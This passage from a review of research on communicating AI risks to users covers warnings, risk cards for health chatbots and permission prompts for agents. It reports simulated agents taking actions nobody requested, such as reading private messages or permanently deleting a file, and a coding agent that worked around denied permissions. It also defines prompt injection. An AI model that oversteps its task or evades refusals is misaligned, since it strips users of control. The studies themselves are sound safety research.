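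The cases people happened to see seemed to matter much more than the introductions. Ventura and colleagues divided the cases into five sets with different mixtures of right and wrong readings. The set a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in trust calibration and 33% of the variation in estimated accuracy, roughly ten times as much as the introductions did.

Much of that gap may come from how the distance between trust and benchmark is calculated. Most of the benchmarks differ from set to set, so the distance would vary between sets even if everyone gave identical ratings. In the general trust questionnaire, for example, the set explained 0.2% of the variation in people's answers, but 12.4% of the variation in how far those answers were from the benchmarks. In the case-by-case trust ratings, the set explained 6.4% of the variation and the introductions another 5.4%. So the cases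 did influence people, but perhaps not much more than the introductions.

This was also a weak test of risk scenarios. The demonstration gave users no cue, because they can't tell by looking at a picture whether a slight change in brightness has altered the result. And the analysis compared people's overall trust with the AI's overall performance on a set, so it doesn't show whether they trusted correct readings more than wrong ones.

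Practice at finding errors doesn't necessarily help either. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), 234 people used an AI to help them judge whether reviews were genuine. A debugging exercise meant to reveal the AI's limitations didn't improve their estimates of its performance or their reliance on it.

People can also apply an advance lesson to cases it doesn't cover, as they did with machine-learning questions in the experiment by Stringham and colleagues. Participants also learned that the language model was good at sociology, but the lesson didn't cover moral questions. Before the lesson, they predicted 16 times that the model would fail on a moral question. Afterwards they did so only three times, and their accuracy in predicting its results on these questions fell from 64% to 12%. The researchers suspect that participants treated moral questions as a kind of sociology. When no part of the lesson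 applied to a question, participants recognised this only 63% of the time.

An introduction should therefore mention a similar case that the scenario does not cover, especially if the introduction tells people where they can rely on the system. Since the effect of instruction also fades, the introduction is best kept for failures that the system can't detect and that could do serious harm the first time they happen, such as the car's failure to brake in fog.

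### Beside the case

When a message appears beside the case, users don't have to remember a scenario or recognise when it applies. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested such messages in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, with 225 people, before exclusions, divided among three tasks. Each task had three groups of 25: one worked alone, one saw an AI's answers, and one saw the answers plus descriptions of where the AI did badly.

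Each participant judged 30 cases. The researchers simulated the AI's answers so that they could set its accuracy at 95% on 20 ordinary cases, 40% on five cases of one difficult kind and 20% on five of another. The third group saw a message beside the ten difficult cases, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance", so they didn't have to work out which cases the warning covered.

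| Task | Difficult cases | Gain from AI with descriptions over working alone | Compared with the AI's own 73% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a hotel review genuine? | Under 50 words; more than three exclamation marks | About 14 points (95% interval 6 to 22) | Lower |
| What does a satellite image show? | Cloud or glacier; meadow or golf course | No significant difference | Higher |
| Which species is this bird? | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | About 8 points (0 to 16) | Higher |

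People working alone were right on 56% of the reviews and about 90% of the satellite images, which left little room for an AI to help with the images. The AI with descriptions wasn't significantly better overall than the AI without them on any of the tasks. All the significant gains were in comparison with people who had no AI, so they can't be attributed to the descriptions alone.

#### Overriding the described failures

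Cabrera and colleagues expected the descriptions to help people correct the AI on the difficult cases, but this clearly happened only with the woodpeckers. People who saw just the AI's answers did worse on woodpeckers than people with no AI, and adding the descriptions removed that harm. Hiding the AI's answers on woodpeckers might have worked equally well. When a system is worse than its users on some kind of case and can detect such cases, withholding its answers may be simpler than warning users about them.

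The descriptions did not significantly help with the difficult reviews, although they contained useful information. Since a review is either genuine or fake, someone who reversed the AI's answers on the ten difficult reviews and accepted the rest would have been right on 26 of 30, or 87%. The group with descriptions was right on about 70%. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. The descriptions included an accuracy figure but no instruction such as "choose the opposite answer".

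#### Relying more elsewhere

The second effect, which surprised the researchers, was that people who saw descriptions beside the difficult cases seemed to rely more on the AI in the 20 ordinary cases, which had no descriptions. In the ordinary cases, people with the AI alone were about 13 points more accurate than people working unaided, and people who also saw descriptions were about 20 points more accurate. The AI was nearly always right in these cases, so higher accuracy mostly means that people followed it more often.

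Cabrera and colleagues call this second effect the more consistent of the two. They suggest that an AI whose errors fall into a few predictable groups seems more reliable everywhere else. But they report no significant difference on the ordinary cases between people who had descriptions and people who had only the AI's answers, so this effect is less certain than the improvement with woodpeckers.

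If both effects are real, they count against the rival hypothesis, since a general impression of the AI wouldn't make people rely on it less for woodpeckers and more for other birds. The descriptions also had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the AI.

#### When extra reliance becomes over-reliance

In Cabrera and colleagues' experiment, extra reliance on the AI in ordinary cases was good because the AI was right on 95% of them. Extra reliance becomes over-reliance when the chance of error in cases without a warning is above the user's threshold, which can happen even if every warning is accurate.

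Suppose the contract system itself marks the contracts that seem amended, and makes the same mistakes as the worker in the earlier example. About 3.1% of its answers on unmarked contracts are wrong, compared with 2% if the marking were perfect. A worker with a 5% threshold can accept the unmarked answers in either case, but one with a 2.5% threshold can accept them only if the marking is perfect. So whether a user can rely on an unmarked answer depends on how many risky cases the system fails to mark.

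Later work shows that users follow such signals, including misleading ones. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people to judge whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. One group saw the AI's prediction, its overall accuracy (80%) and its accuracy for similar people. The researchers chose the cases so that the accuracy for similar people was rightly low for half of the AI's wrong predictions and misleadingly high for the other half.

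Compared with people who saw only the predictions, this group had 45% lower odds of following a wrong prediction when the figure was rightly low, but 88% higher odds when it was misleadingly high. They also followed correct predictions more often. Their average score was 81.5%, compared with 79.0% for people who saw only the predictions and 78.0% for people without the AI. A group that saw ordinary confidence scores did about as well, at 82.5%. The AI alone would have scored 80%, so people with either display did little better than if they had simply followed it. All participants learned after each decision whether they were right, which many real users do not.

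An improvement in accuracy doesn't prove that people have learned when to rely on an AI. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), breaking an AI's advice down by type of input and adding explanations raised the share of decisions in which people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice, from 61.8% to 66.9%. But the change was almost exactly what would have happened if people had agreed with the AI more often, whether or not it was right. Agreeing more often helped because the AI was right 75% of the time. It would have made their decisions worse if the AI had been wrong more often than right.

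The risk of over-reliance is another reason to give users the error rate for cases without a warning. If developers haven't measured that rate, they should tell users that a case without a warning is not necessarily safe.

#### The cost in attention

The time users spend reading is a small part of the cost. If the system attached a note to every amended contract and no others, and reading each note took a twentieth as long as a check, the notes would add 0.005 to the average cost of 0.46 per contract. If the worker began to ignore half the notes, the average cost would rise to 0.73.

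Cabrera and colleagues cite work on alert fatigue, in which people begin to ignore messages they see continually. They therefore recommend short descriptions that cover only failures that are common or have serious consequences. Permission prompts for AI agents raise the same problem. There is still little evidence on how quickly people tire of specific warnings about AI. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a 52-person study of disclaimers, lists two questions for future experiments: how repetition affects people, and how fixed disclaimers compare with claim-specific warnings.

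People may need the messages less as they learn. In an exploratory analysis, Cabrera and colleagues found that participants with descriptions became more accurate over the 30 cases, by about 18 points for reviews and 9 for birds. A system could shorten a message once a user has responded to it correctly several times, and bring back the full version after a long gap. None of these experiments tested this.

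### After a failure

An explanation given after a failure reaches people who have just seen the situation for themselves. Matsuo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation*, tested this with 45 drivers aged 22 to 28 in a simulated automated car. The car couldn't handle curves with a radius under 230 metres or fog that cut visibility below 40 metres. All participants first read about these limits in a manual, along with other limits that they never encountered.

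They then went on 13 drives. On eight of them the car reached one of its limits and asked the driver to take over. On the other five, any fog was thin and any curve was gentle, so the car carried on by itself. Three groups of 15 heard different messages:

- The first group heard only a take-over request: "Take over! Take over!"
- The second group also heard the trigger, for example "Thick fog, take over!"
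- The third group heard the request and the trigger, and later a ten-second explanation of the reason. It began five seconds after the driver had switched the automation back on. For fog, it explained that the car has difficulty recognising lanes and vehicles when it is impossible to see more than 40 metres ahead.

On the fourteenth drive, the car approached a sharp curve and switched itself off without issuing a takeover request. A driver who did nothing would hit the guardrail about a second and a half later.

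| What drivers had heard | Median comprehension score, out of 13 | Took over before the car switched off | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 9 | 4 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Request and trigger | 12 | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Request, trigger and later reason | 13 | 12 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

Adding the trigger improved comprehension but made little difference to what drivers did when the request failed. Most drivers who also heard the reasons took over in time. Matsuo and colleagues had argued that drivers can't tell from a word such as "fog" how thick the fog must be before the car fails. The reasons included that boundary, which a good cue should include.

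The comprehension scores should be read with some caution. After the drives, participants said whether the car could drive itself in each of the 13 situations they had met. The correct answer was "no" for eight of them, so somebody who always answered "no" would score 8, only one point below the median of drivers who heard only the request. The questions gave the visibility and the radius of the curve in metres. Everyone had read the limits in the manual, but only the third group kept hearing them during the drives, so the test may partly have measured how well people remembered the two limits.

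The collisions are a better measure, but groups of 15 are too small to show how large the benefit is. One collision among 15 drivers is consistent with a true rate from almost zero to about 32%, and six among 15 with a rate from 16% to 68%. The difference across all three groups was significant (p = 0.044), but a standard test of just the last two groups, one collision against six, gives p ≈ 0.08. Drivers who heard the reasons also took over significantly earlier than those who heard only the request, but not significantly earlier than those who heard the trigger (p = 0.07). The evidence is therefore fairly good that the trigger and reason together are better than a bare request, but weaker that the reason accounts for the improvement.

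Each driver also met only one failed request, on a sharp curve much like one from a few drives before. The final drive shows whether they took over when they needed to, but not whether they would have taken over needlessly on a gentle curve. The comprehension scores suggest that the third group knew the difference. Participants had no other task during the drives, whereas real drivers might be reading or talking.

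The explanations took each driver about 80 seconds in total and did not significantly increase drivers' reported workload. The delay probably helped, because drivers didn't have to listen while regaining control. Matsuo and colleagues describe an earlier study by Wright and colleagues in which young drivers were more likely to avoid a crash after hearing "crosswalk ahead" than after "crosswalk ahead, scan for pedestrians". A few words seem to be enough during an emergency, and users can see the rest of the scenario afterward.

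They also describe an experiment by Körber and colleagues, who explained take-over requests 14 seconds after issuing them. The explanations made people feel that they understood the system better, but had no effect on trust or acceptance. The researchers did not check whether people's understanding was correct. A developer who tests explanations only by asking users whether they found them helpful could also fail to check this.

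A failure can be explained afterwards only if somebody notices it. A driver learns from a take-over request that the car has reached a limit, but an office worker may not learn that the notice period was wrong until months later. Some failures are also too harmful to learn from first-hand. Developers can get round both problems by staging failures in training, as Matsuo and colleagues did in their simulator, or by explaining one user's experience of a failure to the others.

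### A schedule for one system

The invented chest X-ray system may miss a collapsed lung if the patient was lying flat. Users can see this scenario at all three moments. Hospital staff record the patient's position with each image, so the software can usually detect the risky cases.

| Moment | What the doctor sees | When |
|---|---|---|
| Before first use | The full scenario with both error rates, one X-ray on which the system missed a collapsed lung, and one of a standing patient on which it found one | A five-minute lesson, repeated after an update or a long absence |
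| Beside the case | "Patient lying flat: a normal result does not rule out a collapsed lung. If there are signs of one, arrange an ultrasound or CT scan." | Only when the patient was lying flat and the system marks the image as normal |
| After a failure | The missed X-ray with the collapsed lung outlined, the later scan, and the reason the system missed it | Once the patient is safe, to every doctor who uses the system |

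The lesson prepares doctors for cases where the note is missing because somebody forgot to record the patient's position. It should explain that the note covers only this weakness, and that a result without a note can still be wrong. The X-ray of a standing patient helps show when the warning doesn't apply.

The second condition for the note, a normal result, reduces the number of notes. Suppose a doctor reads 300 X-rays a month. In 90 of them the patient is lying flat, and the system marks 60 of those as normal. Reading 60 notes at five seconds each takes five minutes a month. A note on every X-ray would take 25 minutes, and 240 of the 300 notes would be irrelevant.

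Every doctor receives the explanation after a failure because each may see such a case only once in several years. It should include how many similar X-rays the system has read correctly, since one vivid failure could otherwise make doctors distrust all of the system's results.

The hospital should try the parts separately before combining them, because in Mozannar and colleagues' traffic-light experiment, onboarding combined with on-screen instructions did no better than either alone. It also needs to check whether doctors can rely on normal results that have no note, which it could do by having a second doctor reread a random 20 of them each month. If a year of rereading, or 240 X-rays, found no missed collapsed lungs, the true miss rate would probably be below about 1.2%. If that is still too high for a condition that can kill within minutes, the hospital will need a larger sample before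 telling doctors they can rely on these results.

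## Describing risks for general-purpose chatbots and agents

The chest X-ray system does one job, so its makers can test it on that job, list its weaknesses and detect most of the risky cases. A general-purpose chatbot answers questions about drug doses, tenancy law and what to cook for dinner in the same window and the same tone. No developer can measure an error rate for every kind of request, and a list of weaknesses that covered them all would be too long for anyone to read.

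A chatbot's wrong answers are also usually as fluent as its right ones, whereas a broken web link doesn't load and a failed search returns no results. Users can therefore rarely detect an error from the answer itself. They often have to recognise that they are asking for something the chatbot tends to get wrong.

People form trust in a chatbot as a whole but decide whether to rely on it one task at a time, as Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*. This team, which is not the one that ran the driving experiments, studies health questions, where the mismatch can do harm. In a poll they cite, 32% of US adults had used tools such as ChatGPT for health information or advice in the past year. Many of these people can't check a medical answer themselves, so their real decision is whether to ask a chatbot at all.

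### What generic disclaimers achieve

Most chatbot makers rely on a single line such as "AI can make mistakes". In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review experiments on how people deal with AI errors and find that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, by Kıyak and colleagues, a "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warning did not change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In another, by Spearing and colleagues, drawing people's attention to the source made them more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of the false claims they read. A persistent disclaimer can reduce over-reliance, but the effect varies with the task and the user.

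Blanchard and colleagues see more promise in messages that describe where a system tends to fail. In their main example, an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, adding such descriptions to the AI's answers did not significantly improve overall accuracy. None of the studies in the review compared an error-prone kind of question with a safer one, so it is still unclear whether people check a chatbot more carefully when they know a particular kind of question is risky.

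### Risk cards for health questions

Zhou and colleagues compared the usual disclaimer with fuller descriptions of risk in a preregistered experiment with 500 US adults. A control group of 116 saw only "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a chat window. The other 384 first read one of four sets of cards, which described either the general risks of language models or risks specific to health. Two of the sets also explained how errors arise, for example because a model generates text by probability and its sources are hard to trace.

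Each risk card contained the risk's name, a short explanation, an example conversation about health and a description of what was wrong with the chatbot's reply. In one example, a user says that they and their partner are thinking about starting a family and asks what to prepare for. The reply advises the user and "your husband" to book a medical visit before the pregnancy, although nothing in the question indicated either person's sex. Participants had to wait five seconds on each card, rate how important the information was and say whether they already knew it.

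The cards therefore described a situation and a failure, but their standard format didn't include the failure's likelihood or a recommended action. A user without a husband would also spot the error in this example without help, but might need help to spot a wrong drug dose.

Everyone then read the same five conversations, with unedited answers that ChatGPT gave in January 2026. The conversations were about a blood test that suggested pre-diabetes, months of low mood, loneliness in a new city, knee arthritis and healthy eating. Afterwards, participants rated how much they trusted chatbots for health information and how confident they were in deciding when to use one.

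Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 in the control group and 2.73 among people who had read cards, a difference of a little under half a standard deviation (d = −0.45). It was lower on every part of the questionnaire:

- belief that chatbots are competent, honest and well-meaning;
- willingness to depend on them for a serious health problem;
- willingness to share personal details with them;
- willingness to follow their advice.

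Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones did (d = −0.26, p = 0.021). The cards on how errors arise had no clear additional effect (p = 0.071). Confidence in deciding when to rely on a chatbot did not differ significantly with cards (mean 3.85) and without them (mean 3.97), although the researchers had predicted that cards would raise it.

The control group read no cards, so the fall in trust may come partly from spending several minutes reading about chatbot failures and rating their importance. A control group with neutral cards would have ruled this out. The comparison between general and health-specific cards avoids this problem because both groups read cards. But the two kinds came from different published lists, so they differed in the risks they covered as well as in how closely they related to health.

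More seriously, the experiment did not measure reliance. Participants did not have to decide whether to act on an answer, and the researchers did not score the answers for accuracy. They still describe the cards as a way to correct miscalibrated trust, because people who knew little about language models moved closer to the trust levels of people who knew more. That benchmark is other people's opinion, like the engineers' ratings in the study by Walker and colleagues. If the chatbot's answers were good, some participants may have moved further from the right level of trust.

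#### Differences between tasks

Participants also rated how comfortable they would be using a chatbot, and using a traditional search engine, for five kinds of task. The table shows how much weaker, in standard deviations, the preference for the chatbot was among people who had read cards.

| Task | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|
| Help with living with a condition or impairment | −0.30 | 0.008 |
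| Medical questions | −0.29 | 0.006 |
| Therapeutic support | −0.25 | 0.055 |
| Healthy lifestyle | −0.11 | 0.441 |
| Emotional companionship | −0.07 | 0.596 |

If people had taken away only a general impression, as the rival hypothesis holds, the effect should have been about the same everywhere. The effects in the table seem to differ, but Zhou and colleagues do not report testing the difference. The 95% intervals are wide and overlap, running from −0.51 to −0.10 for help with a condition and from −0.26 to 0.14 for companionship, so the true effects could be equal.

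Companionship was the only task for which every group preferred the chatbot to a search engine. The researchers suggest that lonely people value quick, non-judgemental replies and notice these qualities more easily than the risks. A scenario for this use would probably need to describe a different kind of failure, such as a chatbot agreeing with a harmful plan.

#### Differences between people

The researchers measured knowledge of AI with two questions, one on how a language model produces text and one on how to treat its answers. In the control group, people who knew the least trusted chatbots the most and were the most confident about when to use them. The cards lowered trust most among people with the least knowledge. Only people who knew more were more confident with the cards than without them, and people who dislike analytical thinking were less confident with them.

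These results are exploratory. The researchers ran at least ten such tests, and only the link between knowledge and confidence (p = 0.001) would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for that many tests.

It's also doubtful whether confidence should rise for everyone. Someone who knows little about chatbots but feels sure about when to use them should perhaps feel less sure. The average could have stayed the same because overconfident people became less confident and underconfident people became more confident, or because the reverse happened. We would need to look at people's decisions to tell which.

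#### What readers made of the cards

Participants' written comments help explain why their trust changed but their confidence did not. Many concluded that they should be careful, and one wrote that "we can and should verify all important information before acting". But they rarely mentioned what they would verify or how.

Others did not believe the examples. One complained, "This AI gives substantially worse responses than any I have used", and another attributed the difference to paying $20 a month for ChatGPT. Their doubts may have been justified, since the general cards drew on a list of risks from 2021. Chatbots have improved a great deal since then, and a reader who recognises an outdated failure has some reason to dismiss the other examples.

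Some participants read too much into the cards. One saw a reply that mentioned the user's age and concluded that the system was secretly collecting data. Another took an example about privacy to mean that an AI could retrieve a real person's medical records. A third concluded that AI could not be trusted at all. A writer can reduce both problems by using a recent failure of the version people have and stating what the example does not imply.

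### Giving users a way to check

Health researchers have long found that people respond better to a warning when it includes advice on what to do. Zhou and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 127 papers in which frightening messages were generally effective, and more so with such advice. For a chatbot, the most useful advice is often a quick way to check an answer.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong, but participants weren't told this. The answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The last column averages participants' accuracy on the questions Theta got right and their accuracy on those it got wrong.

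| What came with Theta's answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Without sources, people followed Theta's wrong answers more often than its right ones, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Explanations made people follow Theta more often, whether or not it was right. Sources made people follow right answers more often and wrong answers less often.

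Even with sources, people followed most of the wrong answers, and their overall accuracy was barely above the 50% they would have got by always following Theta. One reason the benefit was limited is that 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When people clicked, they were right on 37% of the questions that Theta got wrong, compared with 24% when they had sources but didn't click. They also spent about twice as long on the question. People chose whether to click, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of people who click. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which users of other systems can't assume.

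Kim and colleagues also found that three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put Brazil's population at 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half, but claimed it was more than two-thirds. People followed wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. Nobody had told them to look for contradictions. A scenario could include that instruction, but it would help only with errors whose explanations contain a contradiction.

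Risk descriptions can show people when to check an answer, which sources alone don't do, but the cards gave them no way to check. An obvious next step is to pair a named kind of risky question with a specific check, but none of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate appears to have done so. Bo and colleagues came fairly close with an experiment that tested a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain passages, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Zhou and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of telling people why a type of question is difficult for the system, which other sources they can use, and when to ask a professional.

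For a question about taking two medicines together, the options might look like this:

| Form | Wording |
|---|---|
| Generic disclaimer | "AI can make mistakes." |
| Risk category | "Misinformation: the chatbot may give inaccurate health advice." |
| Scenario with a check | "When you ask whether two medicines are safe together, the answer may leave out a dangerous interaction and sound just as certain as a complete one. Ask a pharmacist before you take them." |

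The cue in the last version is the question itself, so the chatbot's makers could show the message when someone asks about combining medicines. They could do the same for a few other common questions that could lead to serious harm, but not for requests such as dinner recipes. Like the note on the X-rays, the message should make clear that it covers only one kind of error.

### When an agent asks for permission

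A chatbot's user can decide what to do with a wrong answer, but an AI agent can send an email or delete a file itself. Many agents therefore ask for permission before they act. This lets the user prevent harm, but only if they read the request and understand what could go wrong.

Permission prompts work less well for agents than for phone apps. As Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, an app needs a few kinds of access that its developers know in advance, such as the phone's location. An agent may need many kinds, which it works out during the task, and constant prompts would tire the user and defeat the purpose of automation. In their study of 205 people, participants often gave an agent too much or too little access.

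#### Prompts, automatic review and the user's own rules

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three ways of handling permissions. Each of the 113 participants, none of whom had a professional background in software, supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions in a day of emails, travel and errands. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the participants had given the agent. The other seven went beyond those tasks, for example by reading private messages, buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

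One group had to approve or deny every action. For the second group, a language model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It let eight necessary ones through and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven that nobody had requested. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

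| | Prompt for every action | Automatic review | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who answered every prompt. It was also about 15 points lower than that of automatic review, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent tried to act. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Of the 148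 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, users had approved 133 individually, and "allow" rules had let through the other 15.

Nobody had requested either action involving private information, so a "never" rule would have blocked both without stopping anything useful. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose that rule. Participants set the rule before they knew which actions it would cover, so "ask" may have seemed the cautious choice.

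It is unclear why this group approved more. People with a "never" rule didn't see the prompts it covered, so the more permissive people answered them. That can't fully explain the difference, because 60% of all unrequested actions went ahead in this group, including those the rules decided, compared with 40% among people who answered every prompt. Participants may have felt that their own rules had already protected them. They felt as much in control as the other groups did.

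The random assignment was also imperfect, since Yan later recruited extra people only for the rules group. The results were similar without them.

Approving an unrequested action is not always a mistake. Most participants in every group let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Nobody's money or files were at stake. The experiment shows how closely each design kept the agent to its task, which is related to how good the participants' decisions were but is not the same thing.

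People who answered every prompt distinguished necessary actions from unnecessary ones fairly well. Given a plain description of what the agent was about to do, they approved 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the others. The automatic review could have made this easier, because seven of its ten prompts concerned actions outside the task. But the prompts did not explain why the model had referred an action to the user, and people approved about as many unrequested actions as when they were prompted for every action.

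#### Prompt fatigue

Eighteen permission prompts took about eight seconds each to answer. At that pace, a software developer whose agent asked for permission 200 times a day would spend about 26 minutes answering. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about such prompts and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, about a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests".

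Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93% user approval rate for permission requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because a perfectly careful user would approve the same share if 93% of the requests were harmless. It would be worrying only if users approved harmful requests nearly as often as harmless ones.

Practitioners' habits partly follow the checking rule. In the survey, 77% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, where an error would do more damage, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected, which may mean an error is more likely. Some interviewees looked less closely when the agent worked in an isolated environment, which is reasonable if the isolation works, because it limits the damage. Familiarity and deadlines also made people less careful, though neither makes a given request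 safer.

The survey data are self-reported by volunteers, who may have stronger views on permissions than most people. People who click without reading may also not remember doing it. The true level of attention is probably lower than the survey suggests.

Fatigue also complicates automating permissions. Wu and colleagues trained a system that predicted people's data-sharing choices with 85% accuracy. A system trained on a tired user's approvals could predict them just as accurately and still approve requests the user had never considered.

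### Describing the risk in the prompt

Neither permission study tested the effect of describing a risk. Yan gave all three groups the same description of each action, and Salerno and colleagues ran no experiment. The card experiment came closer because it varied what people read about the risks, but it measured only attitudes. An experiment on agents could fill this gap by showing everyone the same actions under the same permission design and describing the risk to only half of them.

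Salerno and colleagues suggest what such a description could contain. Their interviewees considered whether a request fitted the task and whether they could undo the result. One relied on backups and version control, which keeps earlier copies of files, to make deletions recoverable. The researchers therefore recommend that prompts show whether an action is reversible and how to reverse it, with stronger warnings when it isn't. For the timesheet, the difference might look like this:

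| Prompt | Wording |
|---|---|
| Action only | "Permanently delete an old work timesheet?" |
| Action and risk | "Permanently delete an old work timesheet? Your request was about your trip and did not mention this file. You will not be able to recover it, and you may need it if there is a dispute over your pay. Choose 'deny' unless you have a copy." |

The longer prompt would take several more seconds to read, so it makes sense only for actions that are hard to reverse or outside the task. The system also has to recognise those actions. In a separate test, Yan had a language model sort agents' tools by what they could do. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each category, sorting errors let through 14% of the tools the rule should have blocked. A prompt that wrongly described an action as reversible could do more harm than a plain one.

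A refusal also needs a clear meaning. One interviewee denied several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent was still respecting the refusals. A user who denies access to a password file may mean "don't open this file" or "don't do anything that needs my password", and an ordinary "deny" button doesn't let the user specify which.

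### OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" labels

Some companies show a warning when a user turns on a feature, which takes far less of the user's attention than a warning for every action. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* announced a standard "Elevated Risk" label for certain features of ChatGPT, its browser Atlas and its coding agent Codex. The main concern is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or other material to make an AI system reveal private data or do something else the user doesn't want.

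Internet access for Codex is one of the labelled features. The settings screen shows the label with an explanation of what changes, what risks this may introduce and when access is appropriate. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* page lists risks including prompt injection, theft of code or passwords, and malicious software. OpenAI advises users to allow only the websites and types of request they need, and to review the agent's output and the log of its actions.

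The explanation therefore has much of what a risk scenario needs. The user knows when the warning applies because they are about to change the setting. The failures are specific, and the user can do something about them. But the explanation doesn't include the likelihood of these failures, so a developer can't weigh the risk against the benefit of letting the agent look things up.

Restricting the agent to a few websites is more valuable than reviewing its log. A developer can set the restriction once, and it applies to every task. Reviewing the log takes effort each time and can't recover a password the agent has already sent to an attacker. In the survey of practitioners, 42% admitted that they sometimes skimped on or skipped reading an agent's reasoning.

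The short label alone is closer to a generic disclaimer. It identifies a risky feature but not the situations in which using it is risky, so it does not help a developer who has turned the feature on to distinguish a safe web page from a malicious one. OpenAI plans to remove each label once better safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, but does not specify how low the risk must be. The announcement also reports no test of whether the labels change what people do. The labels also have a contractual role, since OpenAI's help page excludes labelled features from its standard warranties.

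Scenarios that rely on the user to spot the danger are poorly suited to prompt injection, because the user may not be able to see the hidden instructions. As with the misaligned camera, the makers need to deal with the problem themselves. OpenAI does this with Lockdown Mode, which limits or switches off features an attacker could use to extract data, including live web access. The company has been extending it to personal accounts since June 2026. A person who works with sensitive files can turn it on once and does not have to recognise an attack.

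## Testing whether users decide better

To learn whether a warning label, risk card or other description of risk is useful, an organisation has to measure users' decisions both when the system is right and when it is wrong.

### Four outcomes that can come apart

A description of a system's weaknesses can change any of these outcomes without changing the others:

| Outcome | Typical measure | What it leaves out |
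|---|---|---|
| Trust rating | Agreement with "I can trust the system" | Whether people act on it |
| Stated confidence | How sure people feel about a decision, or about when to use the system | Whether they have reason to feel sure |
| Reliance | How often people accept the output or leave the system in control | Whether the output was right |
| Decision quality | Final accuracy, crashes or losses | Whether the user or the system deserves the credit |

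*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes an early study by Bauhs and Cooke from 1994. They found that information about an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice, helped people match their confidence to the system's reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

#### More trust in a weak car

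In *Calibrating Trust through Knowledge*, Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2018) recruited 56 drivers for a simulator study, and 48 finished it. Participants sat in the passenger seat of a self-driving car, holding an emergency stop button, and met up to five hazards on each ride. A weak version of the car could handle one of the hazards, and a strong version four. Thirty-three participants rode twice in the same version. Before the second ride, the researchers explained what the car could and couldn't do, for example that its cheap camera struggled in rain, snow and fog.

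| Average, first ride → second ride | Weak car (21 people) | Strong car (12 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system | 32% → 65% | 54% → 71% |
| Crashes, including ignored traffic lights | 1.00 → 0.38 | 0.58 → 0.42 |
| Needless stops | 0.48 → 2.67 | 2.41 → 1.67 |

The difference in trust between the two cars shrank from 22 points to 5, so people's ratings distinguished them less well. Yet all 21 people in the weak car crashed on the first ride, and only eight did on the second. For the strong car, neither crashes nor needless stops changed significantly.

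Participants may have been right to give the weak car a high rating. Khastgir and colleagues had told them that trust in the system meant trust in its ability to do what it was supposed to do "as advertised to you". By that definition, a high rating is arguably fair for a car that fails exactly where participants were told it would, even though the car still needs close supervision.

The information also made people in the weak car stop it needlessly more than five times as often. Part of this increase may come from the study's design, since a crash ended the ride and left less time for needless stops. The study deducted 200 points for each needless stop and 10,000 for a crash. On that scale, people in the weak car lost about 440 points per ride through the extra stops and saved about 6,200 by avoiding crashes, so their decisions improved considerably.

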